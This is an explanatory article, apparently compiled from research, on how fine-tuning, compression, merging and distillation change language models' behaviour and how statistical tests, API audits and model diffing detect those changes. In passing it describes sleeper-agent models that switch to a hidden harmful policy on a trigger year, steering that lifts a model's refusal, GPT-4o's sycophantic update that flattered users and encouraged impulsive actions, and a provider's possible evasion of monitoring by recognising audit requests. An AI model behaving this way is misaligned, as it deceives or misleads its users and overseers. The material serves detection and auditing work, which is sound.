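# How fine-tuning, distillation and architectural modification change a language model's behaviour, and how the changes are detected

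## What can be changed in a trained model, and what counts as a change in its behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first pretrain it, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well across a very large collection. They then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Most models are changed again after that. For example, people retrain a model on medical questions, compress it to fit on a laptop, average its internal numbers with those of a closely related model, or use its answers to teach a smaller model. Each of these operations can also change behaviour it was not meant to change, such as which requests the model refuses.

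Modifying other people's models is very common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces which models were derived from which among the 1.86 million on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models whose weights anyone may download. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. A derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have wording that marks the description as automatically generated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of downloads from the same platform, describes a layer of intermediaries who compress, retrain and repackage other people's models. Anyone who downloads one of these models may have little information about what its maker changed unless they measure it themselves.

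### How a model turns text into an answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for every pair of positions the layer computes how much the one should draw on the other, and it mixes the contents of the earlier positions in those proportions. The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

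h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors that enter the layer. Both parts add their result to what is already there, so the vector at any depth is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Much of the research on modified models relies on this additive structure, because it means that it makes some sense to subtract one model's vector from another's, or to add a chosen vector and observe the effect.

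The weights are the numbers inside the attention and MLP functions. Training sets them, and they then stay the same whatever text comes in. The activations are the vectors that the layers produce while the model processes a text, so they differ from one text to the next. The architecture is the number of layers, their shapes, and the formulas that connect them.

After the final layer, the model converts the last position's vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If there were only two candidate tokens, with logits 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. The software then either samples a token according to the probabilities or picks the most probable one, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the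 next token.

### What each modification leaves in place

The natural way to sort modifications is by what they keep of the starting model. The starting model is the model before a given modification, whether it was only pretrained or already a finished chat model, and the modified model is the result.

Fine-tuning and merging change a model's weights but keep its architecture. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

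Merging combines the weights of several models of the same architecture into one model, without further training. The simplest method takes a weighted average of each corresponding weight, so the parent models must match in shape. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that a user may only need to choose the averaging coefficients, and sometimes doesn't even need a graphics processor. It also reports that merges make up roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard. Laufer and colleagues found that merges are considerably rarer than other derivatives across Hugging Face as a whole. The two findings are compatible because the leaderboard includes only models that someone submitted to it.

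Quantisation also keeps the architecture, but stores the model's weights with fewer bits, rounding each one to one of a few values. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. Developers hope the smaller model will answer as the original did.

Pruning and conversion change a model's architecture. Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers from a trained model. Removing neurons or layers changes the model's shape, but setting single weights to zero does not, so it is only loosely an architectural change. Conversion replaces part of the architecture, usually the attention layers, and trains the new part to imitate the old. Developers usually convert a model to reduce computation, because standard attention needs a lot of it on long texts.

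Distillation trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. The student is a separate network and may have a different architecture. Researchers can compare the student's outputs with the teacher's to see how good the imitation is, or with its own outputs from before distillation to see how the training changed it.

In practice, people apply these operations one after another. Of the eighteen models derived directly from IBM's Granite 3.1, five were fine-tuned and thirteen were quantised, and two of the fine-tuned models had further models derived from them. If a model at the end of such a chain behaves oddly, any earlier step could be the cause.

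### Behaviour as a distribution

A model's answers to the same question may differ because the software draws tokens at random. Its behaviour on a prompt is therefore best defined as a probability distribution over all the answers it could give, and its behaviour on a set of prompts as the collection of those distributions. This definition depends on which prompts are in the set. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent", a model trained to act normally when its prompt gives the year as 2023 and to follow a hidden harmful policy when the year is 2024. If no prompt in a test set gives the year as 2024, the model's behaviour may look entirely ordinary.

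Suppose a starting model refuses a certain request with probability 0.9, and after fine-tuning the probability is 0.6. The model now complies four times as often, but a tester who draws one answer from each model will see two refusals 54% of the time and may miss the change. Two answers from the starting model alone will disagree 18% of the time, which a tester could mistake for a change. Distinguishing a real change from noise requires repeated answers and a statistical test.

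The usual measure of the distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible outcome, take the natural logarithm of the modified model's probability divided by the starting model's, weight it by the modified model's probability, and add up the results:

KL(modified from starting) = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. If someone receives answers from the modified model and has to work out which of the two models wrote them, each answer provides 0.31 nats of evidence on average. This multiplies the odds in favour of the modified model by about 1.4, so ten answers typically raise the odds from even to about 22 to 1.

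KL divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, but its value depends on the direction in which it is computed. From the modified model to the starting one, the same example gives 0.23. The figure also doesn't show whether a behaviour became more or less common. If refusals had instead risen from 0.1 to 0.4, the result would again be 0.31. The value also depends on what counts as an outcome. The example has only two outcomes, refusing and complying, so the divergence between two models that refuse equally often is zero even if they use different words. Comparing their full text would give a value above zero.

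A change can remain hidden even over many answers. In the earlier example of two tokens with logits 2 and 0, suppose a modification raises the second logit to 1. That token's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.27, but software that always picks the most probable token will print the same output as before. *Diff Mining* (2026) starts from the observation that a behavioural change may not be apparent in a model's outputs, while small shifts in the logits reveal it, even on text unrelated to the behaviour.

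### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what anyone intended

A capability is something a model can do under favourable conditions, while a disposition is what it tends to do by default. A model that declines to explain how to pick a lock may still be able to explain it, and a model that gets an arithmetic problem wrong may be able to use the right method but not do so unless prompted. A lower score after a modification could therefore mean that the model has lost a capability or that its disposition has changed, and these problems have different remedies.

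The evidence suggests that fine-tuning changes a model's habits more than its capabilities. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that fine-tuning mainly modulates existing capabilities and seldom creates new ones. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) makes a similar claim in its title and proposes a way to test it. The test tries to reproduce the fine-tuned model's behaviour by adding a set of interpretable components to the starting model, and measures how much of the fine-tuned model's performance is recovered. High recovery suggests that the components capture the essential difference between the two models, while low recovery would mean that the training taught the model something else.

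Whether a change is intended or a side effect depends on the developer's purposes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless side effect. The company had trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, although no single answer looked wrong. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward signal for that personality favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI intended the playful style, but not the mentions of goblins or their spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instruction as in samples with it.

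This episode raises three questions that are easy to confuse. Word counts showed that the behaviour had changed. Reading the answers showed what had changed, a family of creature metaphors that also included raccoons, trolls and pigeons. The cause is harder to establish. The audit makes the reward a very plausible cause, and OpenAI adds that later fine-tuning data included model-written answers that mentioned goblins. But the evidence for transfer is that two rates rose together, and OpenAI describes no training run that removed only the reward.

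### Judging, steering and planting a behaviour

To calculate the rate of a behaviour from thousands of answers, each answer has to be labelled. Researchers mostly use an LLM judge, a language model that receives the answer and a question such as "is this a refusal?". The rate depends on the judge as well as on the model under study, so changing judges between two measurements can make the model's behaviour appear to change when it hasn't.

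In a steering experiment, the researcher adds a vector to the model's activations at some layer with a chosen strength, or removes it. The vector is often the average activation on examples that show a behaviour minus the average on examples that do not. If the behaviour changes accordingly, the vector has some causal influence on it. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports two contrasting results. In Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, suppressing a direction associated with Communist Party rhetoric led the model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, amplifying a direction for "American exceptionalism" produced assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The Llama direction can therefore produce the behaviour, but there is little sign that the model's ordinary answers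 depend on it. Barez and colleagues add that a direction found on one set of prompts may fail on another, and that successful steering does not by itself explain the mechanism.

Testing a detection method requires a model whose change is already known. Researchers therefore deliberately train models to have a specific behaviour. They call these "model organisms", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology; the sleeper agent is one example. A forerunner was the "auditing game", which the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* under his forum name (evhub, 2019). In this game, one researcher alters an image classifier so that, for example, it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher gets only the altered network and must work out what the first one did, without looking at the errors.

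### Reviewing a model by its difference from an earlier one

The same post contains an early public description of "model diffing". The name comes from diff tools in programming, which compare two versions of a program and list the lines that differ, so that a reviewer can read only those. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, propose reviewing a model's safety in the same way, by examining how it has changed from a version already in use. They credit the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group led by Chris Olah, which to their knowledge first stated the problem in 2018. Older methods for comparing networks mostly measured how similar two networks' internal representations were overall, which is of limited help to a reviewer who wants to know what is different.

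There are two arguments for working this way. First, ordinary evaluations cover only the risks their designers thought of, and a comparison might find others. Anthropic gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became sycophantic after an update in April 2025, and suggests that a diff against the previous version could have revealed the problem before release, though nobody ran that test. Second, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* argues that fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining and makes more targeted changes, so the difference ought to be easier to understand than the whole model. It adds that many worrying behaviours emerge during fine-tuning.

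Two models can be compared weight by weight, like two versions of a program, but a weight, unlike a line of code, means nothing to the person reading it. *ZipLLM* (2025), a study of how to store models compactly, subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-8B from those of three fine-tuned versions and each time found much the same bell curve of small differences centred on zero. Such a diff is trivial to compute, but it consists of some eight billion numbers, so most of the work in model diffing goes into finding better units of comparison.

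Researchers disagree about what model diffing should compare. Barez and colleagues define it as a search for differences in features, meaning internal representations of recognisable concepts, or in the circuits that connect them. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, also count methods that use only the two models' answers and have a language model describe how they differ. The broader definition, which includes any direct comparison of two models, seems better because it leaves open whether looking inside the network helps. Under either definition, a flaw present in both models does not appear in the difference, so the value of the review depends on the quality of the starting version.

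## How can one establish that a model's behaviour has changed?

The most direct way to compare two models is to give both the same prompts and compare their answers. This works for any modification, including distillation into a student with a different architecture, and it doesn't require access to the weights. Chance, the serving software and the judge can all produce differences even when the model hasn't changed, so the tester has to work out whether the observed difference is larger than these would explain.

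### The same prompts for both models

Suppose a tester puts 400 borderline requests to a chat model before and after fine-tuning, and a judge labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance. The numbers here are invented:

| | Modified model complies | Modified model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model complies | 220 | 60 |
| Starting model refuses | 20 | 100 |

Of 400 prompts, the starting model refuses 120 and the modified model refuses 160, so the shift is 10 percentage points. The label differs on 80 prompts, so the churn is 20%. If 40 prompts had moved in each direction instead, the churn would still be 20%, but the shift would be zero.

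The usual test for paired yes-or-no results comes from the statistician Quinn McNemar, who published it in 1947. It leaves out the 320 prompts on which the models agree, because they carry no information about the direction of change. If fine-tuning had made refusals neither more nor less common overall, each of the other 80 prompts would be equally likely to have moved either way, like 80 tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

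p = 2 × P(at least 60 heads in 80 fair tosses) ≈ 0.0000086

That is about one chance in 116,000. When 40 prompts move each way, the split is perfectly even, so p = 1. The test is called "exact" because it uses the coin-toss probabilities directly, instead of the approximation in McNemar's original paper.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the tester had treated the 120 and 160 refusals as coming from two unrelated sets of prompts, the p-value would have been about 0.003, some 350 times larger than with pairing. Some prompts are much more provocative than others, and this variation affects both models alike, so comparing the models prompt by prompt removes most of it. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which two models each get about half of a benchmark right and disagree on 10% of the questions. Ignoring the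 pairing in that case overstates the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2.

Pairing can't make up for too few prompts, though. With 40 prompts in the same proportions, six would change one way and two the other, and p would be 0.29.

The coin-toss reasoning also assumes that the prompts are independent, so fifty paraphrases of one request shouldn't count as fifty prompts. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, applies the exact test to individual tokens. Tokens from the same sentence share a context, so p-values calculated this way may be too small.

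### How much churn is there when nothing has changed?

In the invented case where 40 prompts move each way, the model treats 80 requests in the opposite way from before, but McNemar's test detects no change. Whether this counts as a change in behaviour depends on how many requests the starting model treats differently when it is run twice on the same prompts.

Kübler and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,282 benchmark questions, always taking the model's most probable token, and then repeated the evaluation with changes that should have had no effect. Running the same command again changed whether the answer was correct on 1.31% of questions. Using a different type of graphics processor changed this on 2.73% of questions, and using different serving software changed it on 2.76%. None of these runs had a significant loss of accuracy. The answers changed because computers round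 after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and on which other requests the machine is processing.

In the same experiments, one 8-bit version of the model had churn of 8.71% and practically the same accuracy as the original. Another, which used 8 bits for the attention computation and its stored intermediate results, had churn of 9.03% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy (p ≈ 0.00002). A rule that flagged any model with more than 5% churn would have flagged both.

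Kübler and colleagues conclude that testers should look at the direction of changes rather than churn, partly because they see no principled way to define a null hypothesis about churn. That seems right if the only question is whether a model got worse at a benchmark. It is less convincing for refusals, because a person whose harmless request is newly refused gains nothing when someone else's request is newly accepted.

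A rerun of the starting model can also supply the missing null hypothesis. For each prompt, the tester records whether the label from the first run changed in the rerun, and whether it changed in the modified model. If the modification did nothing, the modified model is effectively another rerun, so the prompts whose label changed in only one of the two should split roughly evenly between them. Suppose the rerun in the invented example changes 8 labels and the modified model changes 80. The split is then at least as lopsided as 80 to 8, and p is below 10⁻¹⁵ even though the shift is zero.

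### How many prompts does it take to show that nothing changed?

Developers of compressed models often want to claim that behaviour stayed the same, but a large p-value doesn't establish this. In the example with 40 prompts moving each way, a 90% confidence interval for the shift runs from about −3.7 to +3.7 points, so the data are consistent with a real change of three points in either direction.

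Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends equivalence testing instead. The tester declares in advance the largest shift that would be acceptable, called the margin, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. With a 5% error rate, and an 80% chance of success if the true shift is zero, the number of prompts required is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn ÷ margin²

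For churn of 20% and a margin of two points, this gives 3,092 prompts, nearly eight times as many as in the invented test. A margin of one point would require about 12,400 prompts. The number of prompts needed depends on how often the two models disagree, not on how hard the questions are.

Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a numerical margin declared in advance. He also collected 1,707 comparisons from public evaluation records, in which the median churn was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The records contain only what people happened to publish, so the factor of five may not hold for compression in general.

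### Errors from the judge, from sampling and from running many tests

A judge's labelling errors can make two models with identical behaviour appear to differ. If the judge mislabels 5% of answers at random, it will err on exactly one of the two models' answers for 9.5% of prompts, or 38 out of 400, and the models will appear to differ on those prompts. The same error rate would make a true shift of 10 points look like a shift of 9.

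Errors that depend on which model wrote the answer are more dangerous, because they can create a false shift. Suppose fine-tuning leads a model to open its helpful answers with a warning, and the judge mislabels one in ten of these answers as a refusal. If the model complies with 280 of the 400 prompts, it will appear to refuse 28 more than it does, a false shift of seven percentage points. It is sensible to check by hand the prompts on which the two models' labels differ, because only those prompts contribute to the measured shift. It also helps to hide from the judge which model wrote each answer.

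Simple automatic scoring can go wrong as well. Singh scored the same model text with a different filter for extracting the final answer, and measured accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 0.232 to 0.566. Kübler and colleagues found that a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. They traced most of this to an apparent bug in the serving software, because the drop was much smaller when they ran the same model on different software. The test correctly detected a change in measured accuracy, but the modification was not the main cause.

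The comparison also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly tokens are drawn. The software divides the logits by the temperature before computing the probabilities, so a low value favours the top token. Temperature zero always gives the top token, which removes most of the noise but can hide small changes in the logits. One can instead sample several answers per prompt at a higher temperature and compare the two models' refusal rates on each prompt. McNemar's test doesn't suit these rates because it requires yes-or-no results. For such scores, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which shuffles the results many times and counts how often chance gives a difference as large as the observed one. The sample size is still the number of prompts, so ten answers to each of 400 prompts give a sample size of 400.

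The same researchers suggest saving money by dropping questions that the starting model consistently gets right or consistently gets wrong. In one benchmark, its answers to 5,604 of 12,032 questions never changed between correct and incorrect over ten randomised runs. Removing those questions nearly halved the test and kept 2,116 of the 2,472 changes caused by 4-bit quantisation. This is a good idea for compression, which mostly changes close decisions, but it is risky for fine-tuning, because the most important change might be on a request that the starting model always refused.

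Finally, false alarms become more likely as a tester checks more behaviours. With 40 independent tests at the 5% level and no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. Holm's correction addresses this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next smallest with 0.05/39, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The invented result of 60 against 20 remains significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.00034.

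*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) applies Holm's correction to 40 paired tests that compare prompts rather than models. Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed items with one prompt and 18 with another. This 15-point rise is not statistically significant, because only five items changed, four to being rejected and one to being accepted, which gives a p-value of 0.38 before correction and 1 after it.

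Holm's method identifies which behaviours changed. If the tester only needs to know whether anything got worse, combining the tests can be more sensitive. Kübler and colleagues tried three ways of combining benchmarks and found that the best choice depended on how widely the damage was spread across them. For one lightly quantised model, pooling all the questions gave p = 0.21, while a test based on the worst benchmark gave p = 0.014.

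### Would any fine-tuning have done the same?

A significant difference between the starting and modified models shows that behaviour changed. It doesn't show that the content of the training data mattered, because almost any further training changes a model's outputs. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct on computer code, then had it continue Wikipedia passages. Their test detected the difference more than half the time after only 42 training steps.

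To isolate the effect of a suspected ingredient in the training data, a researcher can compare the modified model with a matched control. The control is the same starting model trained for the same number of steps, with the same settings and the same amount of text, but on data without that ingredient. For a quantised model, the analogous control is the starting model with random noise of the same size as the quantisation error added to its weights.

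One control run isn't enough, because training involves chance. A p-value from 400 prompts accounts for the choice of prompts, but not for how the results might differ if someone retrained the model with the data in a different order. Singh found a similar effect when comparing two popular methods of 4-bit quantisation, both of which use a small sample of text to decide how to round. Drawing a different sample from the same source reversed which method came out ahead in five of eight comparisons. Fine-tuning involves at least as many arbitrary choices, so researchers need several runs of both the modification and the control before they attribute a shift to the data.

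### Detecting a change from outside

Most people reach large models through an API, a service that accepts prompts over the internet and returns answers. The provider can replace, compress or retrain the model without telling anyone, and the customer can't query the old version. If the weights are public, the customer can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the API's. Otherwise the customer has to compare the API's answers with ones saved earlier.

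Gao and colleagues treat this as a two-sample test. They collect answers to the same prompts from the reference and from the API, and test whether both sets could have come from one distribution. Whole answers almost never match exactly, so they measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. Their statistic, a version of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages over pairs of answers to the same prompt:

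MMD = similarity within the reference + similarity within the API − 2 × similarity between the two

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two API answers at 14, and a reference answer and an API answer at 11. The statistic is 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. If the distributions were the same, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero. Repeatedly drawing both samples from the reference model and recalculating the statistic shows how large a value chance can produce.

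With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. (Watermarking biases a model's word choice so that its text can be recognised later.) It was much worse at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 Llama endpoints, each a single model offered by a single provider, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every Perplexity endpoint they tested failed, and its sampled answers were noticeably more alike than the reference model's. Such differences may not matter to a user, because the test statistic correlated only moderately with differences in accuracy on programming tasks. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers whose endpoints passed.

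The *rank-based uniformity test*, published by Zhu and colleagues in 2025, needs only one API answer per prompt. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the auditor also draws about 100 answers from a local reference model and uses that model's probabilities to rank the API's answer among them. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank. The test requires the reference model's logits, so it only works if the auditor has the weights.

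Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the top few tokens, which contain far more information than the text alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" as a prompt and request one token. They repeat this several times, average the log-probability of each candidate token, and compare the averages with earlier ones in a permutation test.

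They evaluated the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five models, some fine-tuned on just one example. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered model gets a higher score than a comparison of the original with itself, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
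| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap considerably, so the advantage over the algebra questions is mainly lower cost. All three methods detected LoRA fine-tuning poorly, which changed the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning did in the same number of steps.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They could not verify any of these. Two providers declined to share details, though one said it makes changes regularly, and two others didn't reply. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

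A successor, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), removes that last limitation. It looks for "border inputs", prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. Suppose both have a logit of 2.00 and a modification raises one of them to 2.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to about 50.2%, which would take a huge number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the same change makes it about 22,000 times as likely as its rival. When one token is clearly ahead, lowering the temperature instead makes small changes invisible.

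The auditor sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer. This takes fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial APIs. Later checks repeat these inputs and compare the answers. The researchers report that the method is about as accurate as log-probability tracking and costs a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses text alone. They ran it on 131 endpoints.

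A provider that wanted to hide a change could try to recognise these monitoring requests and answer them with the old model. Providers can also block monitoring unintentionally. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which prevented one-token checks there. All of these methods detect that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmful.

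### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows that a developer can miss a change in behaviour despite having both models and many tests. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, the update combined several candidate improvements. These included better use of feedback and memory, fresher data, and an additional reward in reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed one change at a time. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a simpler explanation, that the update focused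 too much on short-term feedback.

The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results, and decided to launch the model.

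The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation), and on Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model.

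Better statistics would probably not have helped. A drift test would have shown only that the new model differed from the old one, which is true of every update. The A/B test measured, among other things, the same thumbs-up ratings that training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to please its raters would do well on it. A paired test on a few hundred prompts that invite flattery might well have caught the problem, but only if someone had thought to write those prompts. OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

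### When European rules treat a modified model as new

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, and a company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider itself. The law firm Freshfields summarises the criterion in the European Commission's guidelines as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice, the guidelines use computation as a proxy for such a change. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, and a third of 10²³ for others.

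This threshold is very high. For ordinary fine-tuning, computation grows in proportion to the amount of text, so someone modifying a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach it. Gao and colleagues could detect a fine-tune of 42 steps on 1,000 examples. The Commission says that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold, which is meant to spare developers who build on existing models. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes, and even a small fine-tune can change what a model refuses.

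A modifier who becomes a new provider by crossing the threshold doesn't necessarily have to run new behavioural tests either. For most models, they only have to document the modification and its training data and have a copyright policy for it. If the original model has systemic risk, they must meet all the duties for such models, including evaluating the model and notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

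The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The threshold applies only to downstream modifiers. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, says that further training by the original provider always counts as part of the same model's life cycle. The threshold would therefore not apply to an update like the one to GPT-4o, which was made by the company that built the model, however much computation it used.

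## What does fine-tuning change inside the network?

The tests in the previous section need only a model's answers. Anyone with the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can also examine what changed inside the network. Much of the research on these changes compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

### The two training objectives

Training needs a number to reduce, called the loss. For each weight, the software works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the loss, moves the weight a small step in that direction, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the steps. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the losses for the two methods as follows:

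SFT loss = −E[log π(y | x)], where y is a given answer

RL loss = −E[A(x, y) × log π(y | x)], where y is an answer the model has just written

Here x is a prompt, π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y, and E is an average over the training data. If the model gives the next token of the training answer a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.30 to the SFT loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11. SFT therefore pushes the model towards the exact wording of the training answer, even if the model would have produced a different answer that was equally good.

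The factor A in the RL loss is the advantage, which measures how good an answer is compared with the model's other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25, so the advantage is 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each of the others. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, computes advantages this way, though some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Developers often add a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model.

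### LoRA

Both objectives can train all of a model's weights or only a LoRA addition. For each weight matrix W that it modifies, LoRA uses:

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

Training adjusts only the matrices B and A. Here r is the rank, and α is a fixed scaling factor. If W is 4096 by 4096 and r is 16, then B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) uses rank 16 with α = 32, which doubles the product BA before it is added to W.

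The saving limits how fine-tuning can change the layer's output. A reduces each input vector to 16 numbers, and B uses these as weights to combine its 16 columns. The change therefore always lies in the same 16-dimensional subspace of the 4096-dimensional output space, a limit that ordinary fine-tuning does not have.

### How large and how concentrated are the changes?

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measured the update, meaning the modified weights minus the starting weights, in a range of small models. In seven released chat models, the update was 1% to 13% of the size of the pretrained weights. In OLMo 2 1B, whose developers published every stage of its training, supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 9.8%. The two later stages, preference training and reinforcement learning, each changed them by less than half a percent.

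It is harder to say how many directions an update uses, because the answer depends on how rank is measured. Any matrix consists of independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. One measure of rank counts the directions that are at least 1% as strong as the strongest. Another, the stable rank, divides the sum of the squared strengths by the largest squared strength. For an update with one direction of strength 10 and 99 directions of strength 1, the count is 100, but the stable rank is (100 + 99)/100, or about 2.

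Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples. The resulting update had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, and its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of random noise. Counting the directions used barely distinguishes the two, since the update used 97% of those available and a matrix of random noise uses 99.6%. Earlier researchers who called such updates nearly full-rank were right by their own measure, but that measure means little unless it is compared with its value for noise.

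The shape of an update reveals little about what the model learned. Fine-tuning the same model on Wikipedia or computer code gave almost the same stable rank as the instruction data did. Altaf also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. Randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in half the pairs left no consistent preference to learn, yet the update had nearly the same shape. Text with scrambled word order produced the most concentrated update, and Altaf doesn't know why.

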